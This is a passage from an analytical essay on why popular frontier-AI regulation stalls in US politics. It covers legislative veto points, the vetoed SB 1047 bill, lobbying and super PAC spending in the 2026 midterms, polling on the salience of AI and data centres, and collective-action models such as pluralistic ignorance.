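The true odds may be even lower, because the data stop in 2002 and popular measures seem to have become harder to pass over time. The political scientist Alan Monroe found that policy agreed with the majority in 63% of cases in the 1960s and 1970s but only 55% in the 1980s and early 1990s. At the state level, where policy agrees with the majority about half the time, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, though these are weaker than what most people favour in polls.

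### How a bill gets stuck

Veto points, the stages at which a bill can be blocked, are part of the reason. A federal bill normally needs a House committee to approve it, the House leadership to schedule it, and a majority of the House to pass it. A Senate committee must then approve it, and 60 of the 100 senators must agree to end debate before the Senate can vote on it. The two chambers have to agree on one text, and the president has to sign it. A bill with good prospects at each of these seven stages can still be likely to fail overall. If it had an 80% chance at each stage, and the stages were independent, its overall chance would be 21% (0.8⁷). The true figure would be higher, because success at one stage makes success at the next more likely.

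The elections of November 2026 changed the numbers. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 seats in the Senate, against 44. Suppose that every Democrat supports a frontier AI bill and every member votes:

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Votes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | None (41 to spare) |
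| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The House count leaves three seats undecided, so the shortfall could drop from 31 votes to 28. The bill needs one more Republican vote for each Democrat who defects.

The number of Republican votes the bill needs therefore depends on the president. If President Trump is willing to sign it, the bill needs only four Republican senators, or about one in eleven. If he vetoes it, supporters need seven more senators and about thirty House Republicans to override him, which means one in four Senate Republicans must defy their own president. Trump has opposed slowing AI down, and his term lasts until January 2029.

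Opponents need 41 senators to keep debate open, and the Republicans have 44, so they can lose three and still block a bill. After the election, Jesse Hunt, spokesman for Leading the Future, a political network funded by the AI industry's investors, said in a statement published by NDTV Profit that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate." He urged supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition.

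His statement is true of ordinary bills under the current rules. The Senate can pass budget bills with a simple majority, but only if their provisions have a real effect on spending or revenue, which would be hard to show for a safety standard. A majority could also abolish the 60-vote rule, as some Democrats have wanted to do for years. Or Congress could attach an AI measure to a bill it feels obliged to pass. Members of both parties are now trying to attach chip export limits to the annual defence bill. Such a bill needs just as many votes, but it is harder to vote against.

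Some veto points lie inside the majority party. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI. In November, according to Semafor reporting summarised by Lau and colleagues, some incoming Democratic committee leaders lobbied against the panel to protect their committees' jurisdiction. That dispute could delay AI regulation even if no one involved opposes it.

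### The precedent of gun background checks

In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Federal law already required licensed gun dealers to check buyers' criminal records. Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, proposed extending the checks to sales at gun shows and online. About nine in ten Americans told pollsters they favoured background checks for all buyers.

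On 17 April 2013, the proposal failed in the Senate by a vote of 54 to 46 because it needed 60 votes. In all, 55 senators supported it, including Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, who voted no because Senate rules would then let him bring it back.

The Senate's rule was only part of the problem. Soon after the vote, Gallup asked whether the Senate should have passed the measure, and 65% said yes, still a large majority but some 25 points below support for the general idea. When wider checks went directly to voters in 2016, Nevada approved them with just over 50% of the vote and Maine rejected them. Support for a popular principle can shrink a good deal once it becomes a particular bill with known supporters and opponents. The joint poll on California's SB 1047 found a similar but smaller drop, from 62% to 48%, when voters heard more about each side.

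Congress eventually passed a narrower law in June 2022, after another school massacre, at Uvalde in Texas. The law added checks on buyers under 21 but did not cover all private sales. If AI legislation followed this pattern, a strict and popular bill would fail by a few votes, and a weaker one would pass years later, after a disaster.

The comparison between gun background checks and AI safety tests has an important flaw. Gun owners number in the millions, and many vote on the issue, so a senator who opposed background checks was often pleasing constituents. No similar group of voters would punish a legislator for requiring safety tests for frontier AI, so opponents of the tests have to rely more on money and expertise.

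### Why a few companies can outweigh many voters

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often defeat large ones. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $100 million each and be worth $4 to each of 250 million adults. The public would gain $1 billion, twice what the companies would lose. But most people wouldn't spend an afternoon writing to a legislator for $4, and one letter would hardly change the result. Each citizen does better by leaving the work to others, since they will benefit from the rule anyway if it passes. Each company has $100 million at stake and could sensibly spend much of it on stopping the rule.

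Olson thought large groups could overcome this problem by giving members something that outsiders don't get, as a union does when it represents members in disputes. He also thought a group could succeed if one member cared enough to pay for the whole effort alone, and he called such a group "privileged". Supporters of AI regulation are in something like this position, because a few wealthy people who worry about AI, some of them in the industry, have paid for campaigns that benefit everyone who shares their worry.

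In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied company takeovers and executive pay in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. He argued that managers usually get the rules they want when voters are paying little attention to an issue. Politicians then have little to gain by learning the details, and the managers know more about the subject than anyone else involved. When an issue becomes prominent, politicians can win votes by opposing business, and the managers' expertise and access count for less.

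If both accounts are right, AI companies should do best when officials are arguing over technical definitions and few voters are following, and worst near an election in which voters care about AI. California's 2024 fight over SB 1047 is a fair test of the first prediction.

### The veto of SB 1047

The bill passed both houses of California's legislature by large margins in late August. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had opposed or criticised it, as had Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Its supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. After obtaining many of the changes it had asked for, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

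Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his message to the legislature, he argued that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, although smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that it ignored whether anyone was using a model for risky purposes and could give the public a false sense of security. He accepted that California might need to act before Congress did and asked a group of experts to help design a better approach. A year later, he signed the milder SB 53, which lacks SB 1047's rules on liability.

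Newsom's argument has some merit, since computing power is only a rough measure of danger. But it doesn't explain well why he vetoed the 2024 bill and signed SB 53 in 2025, because SB 53 also applies only to models trained with enormous amounts of computing power. The clearest difference between the bills is how much they require of developers.

The governor could block the bill alone because the legislature was unlikely to override his veto. An override needs two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the 80-seat Assembly, where the bill had passed with fewer than 50. California's legislature had not overridden any governor's veto in more than forty years.

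Olson's account fits this well. A handful of companies faced a direct cost, while the benefit, a lower chance of catastrophe, was spread over everyone. Culpepper's fits less well, because the bill drew public attention, including national newspaper coverage and comments from Elon Musk. But attention from the press and the industry is different from attention from voters, and Newsom had little reason in 2024 to think that many Californians would remember a veto. Nothing in the public record proves that lobbying changed his mind, and he may simply have agreed with the critics.

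### Lobbying and election money

AI companies have expanded their lobbying quickly from a small base. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in American politics, counted 648 organisations that lobbied on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before. Meta spent more than $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, but that figure covers every issue it lobbied on. American disclosure forms list the issues a company lobbied on but not how much it spent on each, so there is no exact total for AI.

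Election spending in 2026 was far larger. Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they act independently of candidates, took opposite sides. Leading the Future wants light national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter regulation, and its donors include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. NDTV Profit gives these totals:

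| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Other counts are lower. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*, cites a tracker's total of $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. Part of the difference may come from races outside Congress, such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million.

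Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. In June 2026, he lost the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Using federal records, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores alone, 42% of their spending on primaries.

Legislators in other states could conclude from this that the industry may spend millions to end their careers if they write an AI law. But money alone cannot have settled the race, since Bores' supporters outspent his opponents by nearly two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district will not send an opponent of regulation to Congress.

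Leading the Future may also have lost more than it gained from the victory. Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said through a spokesman in October that he would not give again. Sledge found before the election that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him the companies had underestimated how much the public despised the spread of data centres. By then AI had become a prominent public issue, and the industry had moved its money to where it drew less public attention, much as Culpepper would predict.

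The win counts are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without its help. In competitive general elections, its committees spent the most in South Carolina, where they put $4.8 million behind Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a heavily Republican state. Public First won a smaller share of its races, but its winners include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

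Candidates also don't always back the policies their supporters want. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported for governor of Florida, later came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". All this is evidence against the simple explanation that the industry bought inaction. The cautious side reported spending more than the industry did, and both sides lost expensive races.

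Veto points still give the two sides different tasks. Public First needs to help assemble a House majority, 60 senators and a willing president. Leading the Future can stop a federal safety law by influencing the House, the Senate, the president or a committee chair. A dollar spent on access to a few well-placed members may therefore help opponents more than supporters, even when opponents lose elections. But Leading the Future faces the same obstacles as supporters in pursuing its other aim, a federal law that overrides state AI laws, which Congress has not passed.

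### The case for slow lawmaking

The framers of the American constitution made lawmaking difficult on purpose. In *Federalist No. 73* (1788), Alexander Hamilton defended the president's veto while admitting that it would sometimes stop good laws. He thought this harm was small compared with the benefit of stopping bad ones, especially those passed in haste or under the influence of a faction. The 60-vote rule came much later and is not in the constitution, but its defenders similarly argue that a law needs support beyond one party if it is to outlast the next election.

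AI policy offers some good examples of this argument. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 law with a lighter one before companies had to comply with the original. A threshold based on computing power may be out of date within a few years, and the veto points that obstruct new laws would also make it hard to update. Veto points have also helped those who want strict regulation. If a bare majority could pass anything, Republicans might have overridden the states' AI laws while they controlled both chambers of Congress.

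The opposing view is that delay is not neutral. The Roosevelt Institute's *How US Policymaking Institutions Reinforce Inequality and Favor the Status Quo* argues that American institutions favor inaction over change, which tends to protect those who already have power. Veto points block careful bills as easily as hasty ones. Hamilton's calculation also assumes that the country can recover from going without a good law for a while. People who expect AI to remain controllable can accept that assumption, but those who fear an irreversible catastrophe within a few years cannot. The value of slow lawmaking therefore depends partly on the risk the laws are meant to address.

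Britain's experience suggests that veto points do not explain every failure. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass nearly any bill, and the House of Lords can usually delay one by only about a year. Labour has had a very large majority since 2024 but has still not introduced a bill to fulfil its promise on frontier AI. The European Union's laws need the agreement of the Commission, the elected Parliament and a large majority of member states' governments, yet the EU has the strongest rules of the three. The British bill has not reached a vote because ministers have put other subjects first and worried that companies would withhold their models.

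## Does AI decide votes?

A legislator who defies a majority loses votes only if some people in that majority base their vote on the issue. In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 70% support an AI safety bill, but only 2% of those supporters (1,400 people) would base their vote on it. The other 30% oppose the bill, and 10% of them (3,000 people) would base their vote on it.

| | Supporters | Opponents |
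|---|---|---|
| Voters | 70,000 | 30,000 |
| Share who vote on the issue | 2% | 10% |
| Votes at stake | 1,400 | 3,000 |

Backing the bill, as the majority wants, puts 3,000 votes at risk, more than twice the 1,400 put at risk by opposing it. The two risks would be equal only if 4.3% of the bill's supporters voted on the issue (3,000 ÷ 70,000).

These numbers fit gun control better than AI, since few voters would punish a legislator for requiring safety tests. Suppose instead that only 0.1% of the opponents, or 30 people, base their vote on the issue. Backing the bill then wins more votes than it loses. But even if all 1,400 committed supporters switched to the legislator's rival, they would change the result only in a race decided by less than 2.8 percentage points. A legislator with a safer seat could ignore them and focus on donors, party leaders or other bills.

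For AI, then, the most important number is how many of the people who want caution would base their vote on it. Pollsters mostly ask the looser question of how important the issue is, and the answers depend heavily on how they ask.

### How high AI ranks

In late October 2023, Morning Consult asked 2,203 adults to rate 15 priorities. According to Axios' *Poll* (2023), regulating AI came eleventh, below health care, gun reform, immigration, the war between Israel and Hamas, and avoiding a government shutdown. While 69% of respondents were concerned about the development of AI, only 27% called regulating it a top priority. Axios suggested that Congress might therefore leave the matter until after the 2024 election, as it did.

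A list reminds people of issues they might not have thought of. Gallup avoids this by asking, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and letting people answer in their own words. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, no more than 1% of people named "advancement of computers/technology" in any month from March to September 2026, and in four of those seven months fewer than 0.5% did. In September, 31% named an economic problem and 30% named the government or poor leadership.

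Gallup has no separate category for AI, so it might count a person who fears losing her job to AI under unemployment. But only 1% to 3% of respondents named unemployment in those months, so the total would stay below 4% even if all of them meant AI.

An issue can score low on this question and still affect votes. Guns scored even lower than technology, never reaching 1% in those seven months, although many gun owners vote on the subject and senators know it. Gallup's question measures which issues dominate the national mood, and it can miss a small group that will vote on a single issue. The 1,400 committed supporters in the imaginary district are 1.4% of its voters, which Gallup would also report as 1%. The results do rule out AI as the main concern of any large part of the public.

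The polling firm Ipsos found the same split between preference and priority in early 2026. More than 60% of both Republicans and Democrats said that AI development should slow down and that the government should regulate AI. But when people were asked what was on their minds, AI and data centres did not come near the top, according to Ipsos's lead pollster, Alec Tyson, quoted in Feiner's *AI backlash is coming for elections*. Tyson thought that bigger issues were taking up voters' attention and that a new issue would need to be "pretty acute" to break through.

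Brad Carson, who helps lead the pro-regulation network Public First, was more hopeful. He told Feiner that pollsters had never seen an issue climb the rankings faster, and that voters who don't raise AI themselves respond strongly when someone connects it to prices or jobs. Carson has an interest in candidates believing this, but campaigns do try to make such connections. His account implies that AI's rank depends partly on whether candidates talk about it.

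In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% named AI or data centres, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living.

By October, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, AI still ranked fairly low among voters' issues. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. That put it eleventh of 16 issues, just behind gun policy and abortion and 40 points behind the economy. Among supporters of Democratic candidates, 54% called it very important, compared with 34% of supporters of Republicans.

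Pew also asked voters to say in their own words what they most wanted candidates for Congress to discuss. The two most common answers were economic issues (29%) and ethics in government (9%), according to *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai* in the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena. AI must therefore have drawn 9% or less.

### What the exit poll asked

AI looked far more important on election day. Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) reproduces results from a national exit poll of 79,668 voters, in which 56% rated the importance of "AI & data centers" to their vote as "Crucial/Major" and 44% as "Minor/No factor". AI still came last of the five issues listed, behind government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the Iran war (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%).

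Voters could call more than one issue crucial or major. The five percentages add up to 382%, so the average voter did so for nearly four of the five. Gallup's respondents, who had to think of problems themselves, gave about 1.3 answers each.

The item also combined two subjects, AI and data centres. Voters could call it a major factor because their electricity bills had risen or because they feared human extinction, even if they cared about only one of the two subjects. If 40% of voters cared about data centres, 30% cared about AI, and 14% cared about both, the combined figure would be 56% even though neither subject mattered to a majority.

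CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. Those answers don't show which way the issue pushed anyone, or whether it changed any votes. An electrician who hopes to work on a data centre might call it a major factor too. The article also reports that most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby and still mostly voted Republican.

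Questions that forced voters to choose left AI out altogether. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026) gives the results of an NBC News exit poll in which voters picked the country's most important issue from six options. The economy got 39% and the state of democracy 33%, followed by immigration, health care, foreign policy and crime. The more freedom a question gave people to call everything important, the higher AI scored:

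| When | Source | What people did | AI | Highest-ranked issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Axios | Rated 15 priorities | 27% "top priority" | Avoiding a government shutdown |
| March–September 2026 | Gallup | Named the country's top problem unprompted | 1% or less (all technology) | Economic problems, or the government and poor leadership |
| October 2026 | Pew Research Center | Rated 16 issues | 44% "very important" | The economy, 84% |
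| November 2026 | Townhall | Rated issues as factors in their vote | 56% "crucial/major", with data centres | Corruption, 90% |
| November 2026 | Adevărul | Picked one of six issues | Not offered | The economy, 39% |

The rise from 27% to 56% therefore cannot measure how much AI's importance to voters grew over three years. It probably did grow, because candidates who had barely mentioned AI in 2023 were building campaigns around data centres by 2026. But AI ranked eleventh on both Morning Consult's list and Pew's, and answers to Gallup's question and Pew's open-ended one suggest that few voters put it first.

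### What makes data centres different

Opposition to data centres, the warehouses full of computers on which companies train and run AI, has affected politicians' behaviour in a way that worry about frontier AI has not. People who live near a data centre can hear its machinery, blame it for their electricity bills and find out which officials approved it.

Pew asked registered voters how they felt about political leaders who support building data centres in their area, and 61% disliked this in a leader while 8% liked it. Those who disliked it a lot outnumbered those who liked it a lot by 43% to 3%. In the imaginary district, the minority's stronger feelings made up for its small size, but here the majority also feels more strongly. A politician who goes against the majority has few voters to gain. Even among supporters of Republican candidates, three times as many disliked such leaders as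 liked them, although 42% didn't mind either way.

In November, voters in some places also decided directly on data centre construction. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, counts 41 ballot measures limiting construction, of which voters approved 40. The law firm Crowell & Moring puts the number passed at over 40. The measures vary widely in strength. One in Maine pauses data centres for 180 days, while one in Ohio bans their construction. The count also includes a Kansas measure that prohibits a type of battery storage system.

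A ballot measure lets people act on a preference they would set aside when choosing a candidate. A voter who opposes data centres but cares most about the economy may vote for a congressional candidate who supports them, because she has only one vote for Congress and uses it on the economy. On a ballot measure, she can vote against a data centre without giving up anything else.

The 40 victories therefore show that opposition is broad and holds up when people make a real decision. Support for gun background checks, by contrast, did not hold up in Maine, where voters rejected a measure that polls had suggested nearly everyone wanted. But the victories don't show that most yes voters felt strongly, because a vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels.

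The work that opponents do before a vote is better evidence of intensity. Someone has to draft a measure and get it onto the ballot, and people usually do this where they expect to win, which helps explain the 98% success rate. Opponents have also fought many projects without a ballot measure. Data Center Watch, a group that tracks these disputes, estimated that opponents had blocked or delayed $64 billion of development, according to Feiner's April article.

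None of this is much evidence about fear of catastrophe. The researchers who counted the measures had surveyed 1,000 adults in August, and 65% opposed building data centres in their communities. Asked for their reasons, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment (often water), 15% their quality of life (including noise) and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry. One of these wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale, which comes close to the argument for frontier regulation. Others may simply have disliked the companies.

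A town could ban data centres even if none of its residents believed that AI might escape human control. CBS News found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, but by harm they may have meant lost jobs or cheating at school rather than a catastrophe.

A local ban also does little about catastrophic risk, because the company can train the same model in another county. It could also build abroad, though days after the election President Trump threatened to penalise American companies that did so. Enough bans might slow AI by making computing power scarce and expensive. The slowdown would be a side effect of rules that people wanted for other reasons, and it would affect hospitals' software as well as frontier models.

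Worry about frontier AI has none of these political advantages. A possible catastrophe does not raise anyone's bills now, and its victims would not all live in one district. No town council decides whether a company may train a more capable model, so residents have no local official to vote out.

### Who would a worried voter punish?

Voters who want to punish someone for the lack of a federal AI law have to work out who is responsible, and neither party has convinced them that it would do better. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally, the Los Angeles Times reported. The rest were split between the two, with neither clearly ahead. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. In July, Pew Research Center found that 51%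 of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

This is a reasonable response to what the parties have done. The FRONTIER Act has a Republican sponsor and a Democratic one, and it is stuck in committee, so most House members have never had to vote on it. The best-known vote on AI, in which the Senate refused to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, went 99 to 1. A voter who looked it up would find that her senator had almost certainly voted the way she wanted, but she would not learn whether he would support safety tests.

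The parties have also been hard to tell apart on data centres. According to Feiner, Data Center Watch found that 55% of the politicians who had publicly opposed large projects were Republicans. Carson admitted in the spring that voting on AI might be difficult because candidates' positions were not clearly different.

The parties moved further apart during the campaign. Trump praised data centres and said that people who wanted to live in "squalor" should not have one, while many Democrats campaigned against them. By then, 67% of respondents to the AP-NORC poll disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. But he was not on the ballot, and many Republican candidates had distanced themselves from unrestricted construction as the election approached. When both candidates in a race oppose a data centre, voters cannot use the issue to choose between them, even if they care about nothing else.

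A legislator risks fewer votes when voters are unsure whom to blame. If only half of the 1,400 committed supporters in the imaginary district knew how their legislator had acted on the bill, he would risk losing 700 votes by opposing it.

### Were the midterms a mandate on AI?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and some quickly claimed a mandate to regulate AI. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) collected their reactions for Politico in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Greg Casar, who co-sponsored the bill to ban superintelligence, called the result an "early tremor" of a much larger political earthquake over AI. Alex Bores, who lost his primary in June, said that allying with the worst parts of the industry was "kryptonite" for a campaign. Carson predicted that AI safety would be a litmus test for candidates in 2028.

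All three already wanted stricter rules. The comments of Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist who helps run a technology practice, are more telling because she had less reason to see the results as a rebuke. She said that AI and data centres had certainly been a factor and that the Republican message about beating China had not worked where the party needed it. Chow (2026) similarly concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, written for Time, that anger over data centres had helped Democrats win.

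The survey researchers in Talking Points Memo have the best statistical evidence for this view. Among people who opposed data centres in their communities, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican. Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres, which would produce a gap like this even if the issue changed nobody's vote. The researchers therefore adjusted for party, ideology and demographics, and opposition to data centres was still associated with planning to vote Democratic.

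That association could mean data centres won votes for Democrats. It could also mean that people who had turned against Trump for other reasons, such as prices or the war, turned against a building programme he championed. A single survey of 1,000 people in August can't separate these explanations.

*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, which Gardner (2026) wrote with Jennifer Huddleston for the libertarian Cato Institute, separates AI's role in the campaign, its effect on voters' decisions and ballot measures, and the consequences for policy. Claims of a mandate tend to conflate these. AI was prominent in the campaign and the ballot measures passed, but neither fact shows that voters chose their members of Congress because of AI.

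A sceptic can point out that the president's party was heading for a heavy defeat anyway. CBS News (2026) put Trump's approval at 38% in early exit polls, on track to be the lowest for any president at a midterm election. In a second report, CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump" and attributed the result largely to the economy. In NBC's exit poll, 75% of voters thought the economy was in poor shape, and 70% of those voted Democratic. Democratic voters who held this view therefore made up about 53% of all voters (0.75 × 0.70), a majority on their own. Some of them would have voted Democratic in any economy, but many opponents of data centres would also have voted Democratic regardless of that issue.

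The timing also counts against AI as a main cause. In early July, before the public debate over rogue AI agents, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 42% of registered voters saw their coming vote as a vote against Trump. In November, NBC's exit poll found that 44% of voters meant their vote to express opposition to him. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports a similar figure, about four in ten, from the AP Voter Poll. The questions differ a little, but most people who voted against the president seem to have decided to do so before AI became a leading story.

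The swing was also broad. Townhall reports preliminary figures from another exit poll, by the research firm SSRS. Compared with 2024, the margin moved towards the Democrats by 35 points among voters under 30, 20 points among suburban voters, and 11 points among both men and rural voters. A president's unpopularity usually produces a swing across this many groups, so AI need not have contributed much to it.

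South Carolina is one of the better cases for AI having affected votes. Trump won the state by 18 points in 2024, so the Republican senator Darline Graham could lose only if the margin moved by more than that. The swing she would need to lose was well above the swing among men or rural voters, though similar to the swing in the suburbs. Her opponent attacked her over data centres, which may have helped. But the candidates also differed from those in 2024, and a presidential result is a poor baseline for a Senate contest.

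The Democrats won even though just over half of voters had an unfavourable view of their party, according to CBS News, and most Democrats said they were motivated by opposition to Trump. People who vote against a president do not necessarily endorse the other party's programme, especially on AI. In Pew's October survey, supporters of Democratic candidates ranked AI well below the economy, democracy and health care.

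AI as an issue probably helped Democrats in some races, especially where a data centre was planned nearby and the candidates disagreed about it. Nobody has shown that it decided control of either chamber. There is even weaker evidence that voters chose candidates because of the risk of an AI catastrophe, since the exit polls did not separate that fear from complaints about water and electricity.

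A few winners campaigned on both data centres and AI regulation. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, built his candidacy on opposing local data centres and also called for a pause on AI development. If others copy him, anger about data centres may bring people into Congress who want to regulate AI models.

In Congress' first move after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and direct the energy regulator to protect households from the costs of supplying data centres with power. Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, and other senators had introduced the bill in September, so the election did not inspire it, but the result may have made voting for it more attractive.

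## Do people and politicians know what the majority thinks?

A group can vote against what most of its members want. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a research review, describes a survey of American college students that the psychologist Daniel Katz published in 1931. Most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet they consistently voted to keep them out. They wrongly believed that most other members objected.

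Publicising the polls could change policy if people similarly misjudge each other's views on AI and would act differently if they knew what others thought.

### How one cautious person can stop a cascade

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that two groups with almost identical members can behave in opposite ways. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. His main example was a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to legislators deciding whether to endorse a strict AI bill.

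Suppose 100 legislators all want a bill, but each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must endorse it first. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one legislator at each number. The legislator with a threshold of 0 endorses the bill alone. The one with a threshold of 1 follows, which makes two endorsements. That is enough for the legislator with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have endorsed it.

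If the legislator with a threshold of 1 were slightly more timid and had a threshold of 2, the cascade would stop at one endorsement. The legislator with a threshold of 0 would still go first, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two others. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51. All 100 would still want the bill, so a private poll would give the same result in both cases.

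How far the cascade gets depends on whose threshold changes. If the legislator with a threshold of 50 had a threshold of 51 instead, the cascade would stop at 50 endorsements. Few real groups have thresholds spaced so evenly. If two legislators shared each threshold from 0 to 49, no single member could stop the cascade by becoming one step more timid. The model shows that a unanimous group can fail to act because of a tiny difference in its members' thresholds, but it can't show how often this happens.

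These legislators respond to their colleagues' actions, not their opinions. A poll would help only if it made some legislator willing to act with fewer colleagues, for instance by persuading a nervous member that her voters would support her even if only one colleague did.

### When everyone knows and nobody acts

Granovetter's legislators can wait to see what others do, but sometimes people have to commit before they know. For example, members of Congress may have to decide whether to sign a letter that will look foolish with only two signatures. The political scientist Michael Chwe studied this problem in *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (1999). One of his examples, retold here with legislators, shows why people may hold back even when they know that enough others agree.

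Four legislators sit at a square table, one on each side. Each will sign the letter only if sure that at least three of the four will sign. Each has talked to both neighbours and knows they feel the same way, but has not talked to the person opposite.

North therefore knows that three people are willing to sign (herself, East and West), which seems to be enough. But as far as she knows, South might be unwilling. If so, East would know it, and because East has not talked to West, East would be sure of only two willing signers, herself and North, and would not sign. North can't rule this out, so she doesn't sign. The other three reason in the same way, so nobody signs, even though all four want to and each knows that enough of them want to.

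An announcement in front of all four would solve the problem, because each would hear it and see the others hear it. Four private notes with the same information would work only if they also told each person that the others had received the same note.

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), Chwe applied this idea to ceremonies and television. Viewers of the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, know that millions of others are watching the same advertisements. He found that companies tended to pay more per viewer to advertise on the most popular programmes when they sold products that people prefer to use if others do too, such as computers. Advertising on a hundred small programmes could reach as many people, but viewers would not learn that the others had seen the advertisement.

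### Is a published poll a public event?

Anyone can read a published poll, but most voters never do, and those who do usually read it alone. A woman who learns from Axios that 72% of voters want slower AI development doesn't know whether her neighbours saw the article. But Gallup, Pew and Fox News have all published polls showing majorities for caution, so people who follow politics closely can assume that others who do so have come across one.

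Conflicting polls make it harder to know what the majority thinks. During the debate over California's SB 1047, supporters and opponents of the bill could each cite a poll in which more voters took their side. A legislator who relied on one poll could expect colleagues to have seen the other.

Poll results are probably closer to common knowledge inside Congress, where a small group of members and senior aides read the same few publications and follow public opinion as part of their jobs. But polls measure only what voters want, and a member deciding whether to sponsor a bill also needs to know what colleagues will do.

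Votes show politicians where others stand. Marsha Blackburn agreed a compromise with Ted Cruz that would have kept a shorter ban on state AI laws. Once she abandoned it, support for the ban collapsed, and two days after the agreement the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with Cruz in the majority. The vote shows how quickly senators move when they can see which way the others are going. It doesn't prove that the 99 senators had always opposed the ban, since a senator gains little by defending a lost cause. Election results are also public, so after November every politician could know that voters had approved nearly all the ballot measures on data centres, and could assume that other politicians knew it too.

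### How researchers measure pluralistic ignorance

To find out whether people misjudge one another, researchers compare how many people hold a view with how many people think others hold it. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, did this for climate change. They took the actual level of support from national polls by a Yale University programme. In April and May 2021, they had the polling firm Ipsos ask 6,119 other adults to estimate what percentage of Americans held each view:

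| View | Actual share | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Generate wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Tax carbon and use the money to cut other taxes | 67% | 37% |
| Make electricity 100% renewable by 2035 | 66% | 40% |
| Adopt a Green New Deal of clean energy and jobs | 66% | 38% |
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |

Between 79% and 88% of respondents guessed too low, depending on the item. They were no better at judging their own state than the whole country. Education made little difference. People with doctorates underestimated by 27 points on average, and people who had left high school without a diploma by 28.

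The researchers used Yale's own descriptions of the policies, and they argue that a flattering description would have raised people's estimates of public support as well as the support itself. This argument is only partly convincing, because someone who agrees with whatever a pollster proposes adds to the measured support but has no similar reason to raise her guess about other people. The true gap between support and estimates may therefore be somewhat smaller than the measured one.

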